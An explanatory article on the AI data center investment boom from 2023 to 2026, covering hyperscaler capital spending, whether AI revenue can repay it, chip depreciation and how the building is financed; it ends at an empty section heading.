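# The AI data center spending boom that began in 2023 and the debate over whether it is a bubble

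## What the money buys and how fast spending has grown

The AI data center boom is a surge in investment in the chips, buildings and power equipment that AI runs on. It began in 2023, after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 revealed a mass market for AI models that write and converse, and was still accelerating in late 2026. Most of the money comes from the largest data center operators, known as hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, in many counts, Oracle. Much of the demand comes from AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models and sell access to them. Investors and economists disagree about whether AI revenue will repay the investment, a debate usually framed as whether the boom is a bubble.

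### Inside a gigawatt

An AI data center is a very large building full of specialized chips and the equipment that keeps them running. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia; Google has its own design, the TPU. Both do many simple calculations in parallel, which suits the arithmetic in AI models. Fast memory sits next to each chip so that the chip spends less time waiting for data. Manufacturers mount the chips in cabinets called racks, and one recent Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs. Networking cables and switches join the racks so that thousands of chips can work on a single model. Chillers, pumps and fans carry away the heat, and substations, batteries and sometimes on-site gas turbines supply the electricity.

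The industry measures data centers by electrical power. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is enough for about a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that each building at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, draws 103 MW for its computing equipment, and that the first holds about 50,000 Nvidia chips. At that ratio, a gigawatt runs roughly half a million chips.

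A data center's published capacity may refer to IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or facility power, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses and is typically about 1.3 times as large. A company can therefore describe the same site as 1 GW or 1.3 GW, and the larger figure gives a lower cost per gigawatt.

The best available 2026 price comes from Foxconn, which assembles AI servers. Its chairman put the cost of a site built around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion of computing hardware, and leaves about $15 billion for everything else. Foxconn sells racks and is not a neutral source, but Epoch AI reached a similar split in November 2025, estimating $44 billion per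 gigawatt of IT power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Other 2025 estimates ranged from $35 billion (the brokerage Bernstein) to $50–60 billion (Nvidia), according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

Epoch AI estimates that owning such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, including running costs, a return on capital and the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity is a modest part of the total, at $1.3 billion a year by Foxconn's estimate.

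### Four accounting terms

Capital spending, or capex, is money paid for assets that last several years, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after it pays its running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capital spending. Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its assumed useful life. It lowers reported profit but involves no cash payment.

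A hypothetical company has operating cash flow of $100 million a year, before taxes and interest. In its first year it buys $60 million of servers and assumes they will last six years. Free cash flow is $40 million, but depreciation is only $10 million, so profit is $90 million. In the second year it buys another $120 million of servers. Free cash flow falls to minus $20 million, so the company must borrow or draw on savings, but depreciation rises to only $30 million and profit is still $70 million. If the company had assumed a three-year life, it would have spent the same amount of cash, but second-year depreciation would have been $60 million and profit $40 million.

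Reported earnings depend a good deal on how long a company assumes its equipment and buildings will last. Alphabet generally assumes a useful life of six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for data centers. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026.

### The growth in spending

Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from $154 billion in 2023 to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to the asset manager Vanguard (Baynes 2026). Analysts' consensus forecast for 2026, as of July 31, was $777 billion, about five times the 2023 total. Measuring from 2023 makes the growth look slightly faster, because the five companies spent a little less that year than in 2022. Amazon's cloud division cut its spending in the first year after ChatGPT's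 release, and Google needed more than a year to speed up its building.

Vanguard's series probably leaves out most finance leases, which are long-term contracts under which a company pays for equipment over its useful life, much as if it had borrowed to buy it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* includes new finance leases and puts the same five companies' spending at nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. The companies also define capital spending differently. On their earnings calls, Microsoft includes new finance leases, Meta includes only the repayments on its leases, and Alphabet and Oracle report only cash purchases, according to Epoch AI's review of their filings.

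Charles Fitzgerald, who has tallied this spending for a decade on the blog Platformonomics, published the most recent quarterly figures on October 30 in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including finance leases. That was 84% more than a year earlier and nearly as much as the four spent in all of 2024. The table shows this quarterly spending alongside their 2025 spending, from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and the guidance (a company's own forecast) that each gave in October.

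| Company | 2025, actual | Q3 2026, actual | 2026, October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $134.7 billion | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $91.5 billion | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $416.4 billion | over $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

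The 2025 total matches Vanguard's $416 billion by coincidence, because Fitzgerald counts four companies with leases, while Vanguard counts five. Amazon's guidance and its third-quarter figure are not directly comparable, because the guidance is for cash spending and the quarterly figure includes leases. Amazon's spending also covers warehouses and trucks. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the quarter's $78.7 billion.

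Some totals for 2026 are larger. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of $828 billion, which combines the top of the same four companies' guidance with as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI lab xAI. The total is larger because it includes another company, not because anyone raised their estimate of how much is being built.

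### Why they spend

Amazon, Microsoft and Google build mainly to rent out computing power. Together they hold about 65% of the global cloud market, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga. Google also needs capacity for Search, YouTube and its Gemini models. Oracle rents computing power to OpenAI on a large scale.

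Meta has no comparable cloud business. It uses its data centers to improve its own products, including advertising and Muse, the personal AI agent it launched in 2026. The company told investors in October that Muse takes a lot of computing to run and that it expects to improve the agent's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. Meta's return therefore depends on its own products, and their income is harder to trace to a particular data center than a cloud customer's payments are.

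The labs need computing power to train models and serve them to users, and OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that the largest AI data center in operation as of November 2026 was Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW of IT power. A lab's rent pays for a building already counted in a hyperscaler's capital spending, so adding the two would count the same capacity twice.

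Executives argue that building too little is riskier than building too much. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" on the October earnings call. He granted that spreading the cost over 25 years would be more convenient, but said the opportunity was not arriving on that schedule. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." If so, companies that build too little lose sales now and may lose customers to competitors.

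Hood's statement is consistent with the 48% growth in revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that quarter. Her statement is better evidence about 2026 than about the years when buildings now on order will open, and it doesn't show where the customers get their money. Not all shareholders were persuaded. Amazon's shares fell roughly 7% after its results, although weak sales outside its cloud business contributed to the fall.

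### Stargate and Hyperion

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in US data centers and secure 10 GW of capacity by 2029. Stargate consists of separate projects with different owners. At Abilene, the first site, the developer Crusoe builds the data center, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

Abilene is the only part of the project that has been built. Its first building was fully running in September 2025, and four were running by May 2026. In September, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around November 1, slightly after the third-quarter completion it had projected in April. It puts the completed campus at 824 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500 billion target.

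The partners also dropped a plan to expand the Abilene data center. Talks stalled over financing and OpenAI's changing requirements, according to a Bloomberg report cited in w.media's *Did Oracle and OpenAI scrap Texas data center expansion plans?* (2026). OpenAI moved the capacity to other locations, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900 MW site with Crusoe.

Six more US sites were under way by April 2026, in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the planned total for all seven sites at over 9 GW of facility power and projected that five of the six would be finished at the end of 2028. The exception is Lordstown, Ohio, where satellite images showed cleared land but no large data center, and the town has banned future data centers. The site in Milam County, Texas, had no computing power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate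 Milam*.

In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, OpenAI said it had already passed the 10 GW goal. That goal was to secure capacity, which a signed contract can do years before a building opens. In August, OpenAI added a 20-year lease on a SoftBank campus in Ohio with at least 10 GW of planned power supply. The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028, and construction should run through 2032, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). By November, the company was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027, after candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won in the US elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

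Meta's Hyperion site in rural Louisiana covers more than three times the area of Central Park. Meta plans nearly 10 million square feet of buildings and 5 GW of power there, and in July 2026 it raised its stated investment from $10 billion to $50 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* gives a projected total above $200 billion. The larger figure looks closer to the cost of a finished campus, because the IT hardware for 5 GW of computing would alone cost about $150 billion at Epoch AI's prices.

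No part of Meta's Hyperion data center was running in late November 2026. Three buildings looked complete from above in September, but according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, the opening date depends on the gas turbines that will power them. Epoch AI projects 1,117 MW of IT power by the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW, at a cost of $78.2 billion, by the end of 2029.

### The share of the economy

Hyperscalers' total spending is a poor guide to the effect on the US economy, because they also build abroad, not all of their spending is for AI, and other companies invest too. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for this and forecasts about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. The US portion equals 1.8% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a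 year. Goldman estimates that earlier technology build-outs peaked at between 2% and 5% of GDP, so the current one is large but not unprecedented. It is also unusually concentrated. Five hyperscalers accounted for 30% of all capital spending by companies in the S&P 500 share index in 2025, up from 13% in 2020, according to S&P Global (2026).

Data center spending adds less to GDP growth than its size suggests because much of the equipment is imported. GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians add a country's spending and exports, then subtract its imports. If a company in Texas buys $100 of servers and $70 of that value comes from abroad, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70, and GDP rises by $30. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them. Much of the server assembly also happens abroad, increasingly in Mexico.

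Carpinelli and colleagues used the national accounts to estimate how much technology investment contributed to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter, it appeared to add more than one percentage point to annualized growth. After they subtracted technology imports, the contribution was almost 0.3 points in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. On average that was around 20% of US growth, well below the claims then circulating that AI investment accounted for most or all of it. These estimates could overstate AI's contribution because they include ordinary computers and software. They could also understate it because official statistics may miss part of the income that American chip designers earn on hardware made overseas.

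### Three meanings of "bubble"

People who call the boom a bubble may have any of three problems in mind. Shares or other financial claims may cost more than the cash they will earn can justify. There may be more data centers than can earn back their cost. Or credit may be fragile, because construction depends on loans that lenders could stop renewing.

Shares can be overpriced even when every data center is full and paid for in cash. If buyers of the shares expected profits of $20 billion and the company earns $10 billion, shareholders lose money even though the servers keep running. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in October 2026, just after it reported that cloud revenue had more than doubled. The fall shows how far a share price can move while demand for computing is strong, though it does not prove that the earlier price was too high.

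Companies can overbuild even if their shares aren't overpriced and they haven't borrowed. A company might use its own cash to build ten data centers, find customers for six, and cut its rents to fill the other four. It would then earn back less than it spent. But if investors had expected this, its shares would have been fairly priced, and no lender would lose money.

A sound data center project can still lose its financing. A developer might have a fairly valued campus and a reliable tenant on a 20-year lease, but have funded construction with three-year loans. If lenders pull back because of losses elsewhere, the developer cannot refinance, and work stops on a project that would have paid for itself. The Abilene expansion is a faint parallel, because financing was reportedly one obstacle and another company wanted the neighboring site. But OpenAI also changed its own plans, which makes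 the comparison less clear.

One problem can also cause another. Empty data centers push down the rents that borrowers need to make their loan payments, and a fall in share prices makes it more expensive for a company to raise money to finish its projects.

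## Whether AI revenue can cover the cost

A data center earns back its cost only if people and businesses pay enough for the AI that runs in it. These payments are called end-customer revenue, which excludes payments between AI companies and their suppliers. The best-known estimate of how much end-customer revenue is needed to cover the cost of the boom comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He first published it in September 2023 and has updated it three times.

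### Cahn's calculation

Cahn starts with Nvidia's run-rate data center revenue, which is one quarter's sales multiplied by four. He doubles it to cover other data center costs, such as buildings, generators and energy. He then doubles the result to allow a 50% margin for the companies between Nvidia and the final customer, which leaves them half of what the customer pays for their remaining costs and profit.

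In *AI's $1.5T Question* (July 2026), Cahn used Nvidia's projected fourth-quarter sales to arrive at $1.5 trillion. He checked this by doubling the $750 billion that most forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026, to account for the margin, which gives the same figure. The table shows all four results. Dividing each by four gives the implied Nvidia sales, and dividing by two gives the data center cost.

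| Published | Implied Nvidia sales, per year | Implied data center cost | Revenue required |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Cahn explains in his July post that the $1.5 trillion is the revenue one year's spending must earn over the equipment's whole life, not each year. The lifetime total for all spending since ChatGPT's release is roughly $3 trillion. Cahn's earlier wording made the requirement easy to mistake for a yearly one. In Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* (2024), he compared the lifetime requirement with the AI revenue he assumed technology companies would earn in a single year, and called the gap a $500 billion hole.

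As an illustration, the four lifetime totals add up to about $3.1 trillion, or roughly $630 billion a year over five years. If companies go on spending $750 billion a year, each year's data centers will need $300 billion a year in revenue for five years. By the fifth year there will be five sets of data centers to pay for, which will require $1.5 trillion a year. That yearly target applies only if spending continues at this pace for several more years.

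### Testing the premises

Doubling Nvidia's sales may overstate the cost of building data centers. Foxconn's price of $47 billion per gigawatt includes about $32 billion of computing hardware. If Nvidia received all $32 billion, the multiplier would be about 1.5 and Cahn's requirement would fall to $1.1 trillion. But some of the money goes to other suppliers, so the multiplier should be higher than that. Cahn thinks his method increasingly underestimates the cost, because Nvidia's sales leave out Google's TPUs and other companies' chips, and memory has become much more expensive.

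The 50% margin is close to what Anthropic has achieved. The company spent 48 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from $2.51 in early 2025, according to an analysis of its stock market filing in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The figure rose to nearly 59 cents in the third quarter, based on the almost $10 billion of computing costs given in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

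However, the cloud companies that rent computing to Anthropic also take a profit. Amazon's cloud division kept about 39% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, and Google's kept 36%. If those margins apply to Anthropic's rent, only about 36 cents of each customer's dollar goes toward running and paying for data centers, and Cahn's second multiplier should be closer to three than two. But the cloud companies could recover the cost of the equipment from less revenue if they accepted lower margins than they earn today.

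Cahn also leaves out the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders expect. If they expect 10% a year, recovering $750 billion in five equal yearly payments takes about $198 billion a year, or $990 billion in total. Doubling that for the margin raises the required revenue from $1.5 trillion to almost $2 trillion.

Other omissions make the target too high. Hyperscalers' capital spending also pays for ordinary cloud computing and, at Amazon, for warehouses, which AI revenue does not have to repay. Some of the return on AI is also not counted as AI revenue. Meta's return comes mainly from more effective advertising, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (Wang Xinlin, 2026), a Chinese report on the October results. Meta's third-quarter revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, by about $13 billion, to $64.6 billion. Even if AI caused all of that growth, which is unlikely, it would add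 only about $53 billion a year.

AI may also reduce advertising income. Google Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and Chittum reports that investors fear AI is taking business from it. Hyperscalers can also use AI to cut their own costs, which raises profit but not revenue. But adding their customers' savings to AI revenue would count the same benefit twice, because those savings are why customers pay for AI.

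### What the labs earn

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because the company had to publish them before listing its shares in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. Contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

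OpenAI is still private, so its numbers come from leaks. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the second quarter, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Together, the two labs had about $27 billion in revenue in the quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. That is about a sixth of the illustrative $630 billion and roughly five times their revenue a year earlier. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, their revenue would pass $630 billion in under three years and $1.5 trillion in about four. Total AI revenue is already higher than $108 billion, because Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies also sell AI products.

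Much of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers. They were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to the filing. That shows how useful they find the product, but most large customers have no long-term contract and could cut back quickly. Two of them each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

The labs' profits also matter, because a lab that loses money is paying part of its rent with investors' cash. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing and recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At current rents, Anthropic's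 revenue therefore comes close to covering its costs, while OpenAI's covers less than half.

### Three ways to misread the revenue figures

Headlines often give run-rate revenue, which for a fast-growing company is far above its revenue over the past year. Anthropic calculates its run-rate by multiplying the previous 28 days' revenue by 13, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026). This gave $9 billion at the end of 2025, while the company's revenue for the whole year was $4.6 billion. Both figures are correct, but the run-rate is based only on December's revenue.

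OpenAI's method of calculating its run-rate is less clear. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, the company adds income from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal story that put the run-rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. Quarterly revenue can still grow while the run-rate is flat. If $50 billion is accurate, OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. But if the run-rate stays at that level, quarterly growth will stop in early 2027.

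The labs also account differently for sales through cloud platforms. Anthropic reports these sales gross, so when a customer buys $100 of its models through Amazon, it reports $100 of revenue and records Amazon's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI reports some partner sales net, counting only its own share. OpenAI has told investors that gross reporting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require gross reporting because it sets the price and delivers the service.

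In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Long Yue (2026), in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting. Reporting revenue net of their share would have lowered the year's total modestly, by about $350 million, or 8%. If the same proportions held in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's net revenue would have been about $15.7 billion instead of $17 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's.

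A third mistake is to add cloud revenue to lab revenue. If a software company pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spends $59 of it renting computers from Amazon, Anthropic and Amazon together report $159 of revenue, though only $100 came from an end customer.

Cloud revenue is the hyperscalers' main evidence that their spending is paying off. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39% to $46 billion at Amazon's cloud division, 48% to about $33 billion at Microsoft's Azure and 103% to about $31 billion at Google Cloud, Wang reports. Their combined revenue was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier. Customers are clearly renting the new capacity, but part of the increase is rent from AI labs, including OpenAI, which cannot yet pay it from sales. Some of Google's growth also came from selling TPU systems outright, which brings in one-time revenue rather than recurring rent.

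### How long the chips last

Whether revenue covers the cost also depends on how many years a chip can earn money. The lifespan a company assumes for its hardware greatly affects its reported profit. For $100 billion of servers, depreciation is $16.7 billion a year over six years and $33.3 billion a year over three.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers of inflating profits by understating depreciation. He wrote on X that they had lengthened the assumed lives of their servers while buying Nvidia chips with a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

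Nvidia responded in a memo to analysts that its chips really do last the four to six years its customers assume, and that A100 chips released in 2020 were still heavily used. The chief executive of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said that when a contract for a batch of H100 chips ended, a new customer rented them at 95% of the original price. Both companies benefit if investors believe that old chips hold their value. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its own estimate to five and a half.

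A chip that still works may not earn enough to repay its price. Cahn made this argument in 2024, when Nvidia had announced the B100, a chip with 2.5 times the performance of the H100 for 25% more money. Buyers of the new chip would pay half as much for the same computing power, so owners of the old one would eventually have to lower their rents. They would still keep it running, because electricity is a small part of a data center's cost and even a low rent is better than none. High utilization of old chips is therefore weak evidence that they were a good investment, and the rent they earn is much better evidence.

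Rental prices in 2026 seem to favor chip owners. Anthropic states in its filing that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Customers would have little reason to pay extra for immediate access if they expected computing to stay plentiful. But the filing doesn't give the age of the chips, and a shortage can keep the price of old equipment high without making it last longer. The previous shortage, in late 2023, had almost entirely disappeared by June 2024, according to Cahn.

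### Railways, phone networks and pricing power

Defenders of the spending often compare it with the building of the railways. Many early investors lost money, but the tracks stayed in use and the economy grew around them. Cahn accepts that AI will create a great deal of value and thinks cheap computing will help startups, but he is concerned for the people who pay for the data centers.

Cahn argues that the owner of a railway between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge more because there is room for only so many tracks, which limits competition. Computing power is closer to a commodity that customers buy by the hour, and new companies keep entering the business. When equipment is expensive to buy but cheap to run, competitors tend to cut prices until they barely cover running costs, as airlines have often done. Unlike railway track, chips also have to compete with much better versions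 every couple of years.

So far, the large cloud companies have more pricing power than one would expect from this argument. Their operating margins of 36% to 39% are far higher than an airline's. But those margins cover all cloud services, not just AI, and the companies earned them while customers were competing for capacity, so the margins are a poor guide to what happens if supply catches up with demand.

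In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable far ahead of demand, and many went bankrupt. Evans mostly rejects the comparison with AI data centers because demand for AI computing is well ahead of supply. He prefers a comparison with mobile networks, where data traffic has grown more than 1,500-fold in 15 years. Mobile operators spend about $200 billion a year on equipment and earn about $1 trillion in revenue, but their shares have been flat for decades because most of the profit went to companies whose products run over the networks. If AI follows the same pattern, data centers could be essential and fully used but still be poor investments.

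### Is computing power scarce?

The main reply to Cahn's argument about pricing power is that demand for computing exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to measure this in tokens, the short chunks of text that AI models read and write. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the analysis represents the views of its two authors, not those of Epoch AI.

One paper estimates how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's supply, could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate was adjusted to match 111 measured test runs of a closely related model. Together, the chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests, but only 500 million when each request contained 128,000 tokens, as a long coding session might. The paper estimates that this capacity grows 3.4-fold each year as companies install more and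 better chips.

Demand is harder to measure than supply. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has the total for all providers, as estimated by the technology newsletter Exponential View. If demand grew tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4 times, demand would nearly triple relative to supply every year. That could not continue for long, because prices would rise or companies would have to ration access. Anthropic has already reduced usage limits at peak hours.

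The growth rates support the claim that capacity is getting tighter, but they do not show that the world has run out. Exponential View's estimate of total use works out to about 5 billion tokens read or written per second. Epoch AI's analysis finds that the chips it modeled could handle all of that if requests were short or medium in length, but not if they were long. Token counts also mix small, cheap models with large, expensive ones, and part of the growth happened because prices fell.

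Revenue grows more slowly than token use when token prices fall. If use grows tenfold while the average price falls by 80%, revenue only doubles. Some customers are also reaching the limits of their budgets. Uber had spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools by spring, and its chief operating officer said it was not always easy to connect the spending to specific gains, according to Evans. Other companies were tightening controls on employees' use, although Salesforce increased its budget tenfold.

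Evans expects the shortage to be temporary because so much new capacity is coming. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders in May 2026 that if the company had built too much, it could rent out the excess. That would protect Meta if it alone had overestimated its needs, but if AI as a whole needed less computing than expected, the other hyperscalers would also be trying to rent out spare capacity, and rents would fall.

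## How the building is financed and who bears the losses

### From cash to outside money

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers paid for data centers with cash from their existing businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that cash capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 if both kept growing at recent rates. It fitted a constant growth rate to each, using data from company filings for the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and capital spending about 70%.

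The estimate is a simple extrapolation and doesn't model the extra cash that new data centers might bring in. Starting the cash flow trend at a different date moves the crossing point between the second and fourth quarters. Adjusting for seasonal swings delays it by about a quarter, partly because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year.

In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. Free cash flow was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion at Meta and plus $18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to Wang Xinlin. Epoch AI's trends had implied that spending would not overtake cash flow until early 2027 at Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 at Meta.

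Some of these figures need adjusting. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine during the quarter and built up an inventory of TPUs to sell. Microsoft spent less than planned because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and it relies more on finance leases, which use little cash at signing. The larger cash loss in the title of Yildirim's *Amazon's $42.4 Billion Cash Burn Delivers Final Blow* (2026) covers twelve months, not the quarter.

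These companies can have negative free cash flow without being in trouble. Phillips (2026) notes in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But Wang Xinlin reports that S&P Global expects six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029. If so, they will need outside money for several years.

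### Who owns the assets and who owes the debt

If demand for a data center falls, the size of the loss depends on rents and resale prices, but contracts determine who bears it. The table shows the main arrangements. A neocloud is a younger company that mainly rents out AI chips and relies heavily on borrowing. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company set up to own and borrow against one project.

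| Arrangement | Who owns the asset | Who owes the debt | Who loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds (Microsoft, Amazon) | The company | The company | Its shareholders, and bondholders only if it defaults |
| New shares (Alphabet) | The company | Nobody | Old and new shareholders |
| Special-purpose vehicle (Meta's Hyperion) | The vehicle | The vehicle | Its investors and lenders, minus any payment under a guarantee |
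| Loan secured on chips (CoreWeave) | The neocloud | The neocloud | Its shareholders, then its lenders |
| Long lease (Oracle) | The landlord | The landlord | The tenant, then the landlord and its lenders if the tenant defaults |

The five hyperscalers' new debt equaled 9% of their capital spending in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). Their total debt reached about $700 billion. Every company except Oracle owed about one year's earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, or less. Bondholders of those four companies are therefore well protected, and shareholders would bear most of the loss from a half-empty data center.

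A share sale creates no debt, but it divides future profits among more shares. Alphabet's $84.75 billion sale in June 2026 was the largest ever by a company already on the stock market. Only $44.75 billion of that, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, was for general purposes such as AI spending. The other $40 billion is a program of gradual sales, mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards.

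In October 2025 Meta announced a special-purpose vehicle, a venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, to finance its Hyperion campus. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The venture is to develop about $27 billion of buildings and long-lived equipment, and it leases the campus to Meta.

The first lease lasts only four years, although Meta can extend it. Lenders would normally hesitate to finance a building on such a short lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta compensates the venture, up to a cap. Meta gains flexibility and keeps the venture's debt off its balance sheet, but it still bears part of the risk that nobody else will want the campus. Blue Owl's investors and the lenders bear any loss beyond the cap.

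Investors have also tried this with chips, which lose value much faster than buildings. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a vehicle that would buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom, a chip company that supplies Anthropic, would support the chips' resale value for the lenders with the first claim on them. At the time, no one had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

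CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, pioneered loans secured on chips. It signs a customer to a multi-year contract, then borrows against the contract and the chips needed to fulfill it. A group led by Blackstone lent it $7.5 billion this way in 2024. The customer's payments go toward repaying the loan, so the lender's main protection is a reliable customer. The chips are weaker protection, because the lender would probably have to sell them when customers were scarce.

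A hyperscaler can also rent a building from a developer, which often borrows from private lenders to build it. FactSet estimates that the five companies have about $820 billion in lease-related commitments not yet recorded as liabilities, more than their total debt. Oracle is the most exposed, with signed leases of 15 to 19 years that start between its 2027 and 2029 fiscal years and total almost three times its planned capital spending for fiscal 2027.

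Oracle took on these obligations largely to build for OpenAI. In July, the rating agency S&P downgraded Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, citing its rising spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Oracle had raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in the fiscal year that ended in May, and planned to raise about $40 billion more in the next.

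### What Anthropic has promised to pay

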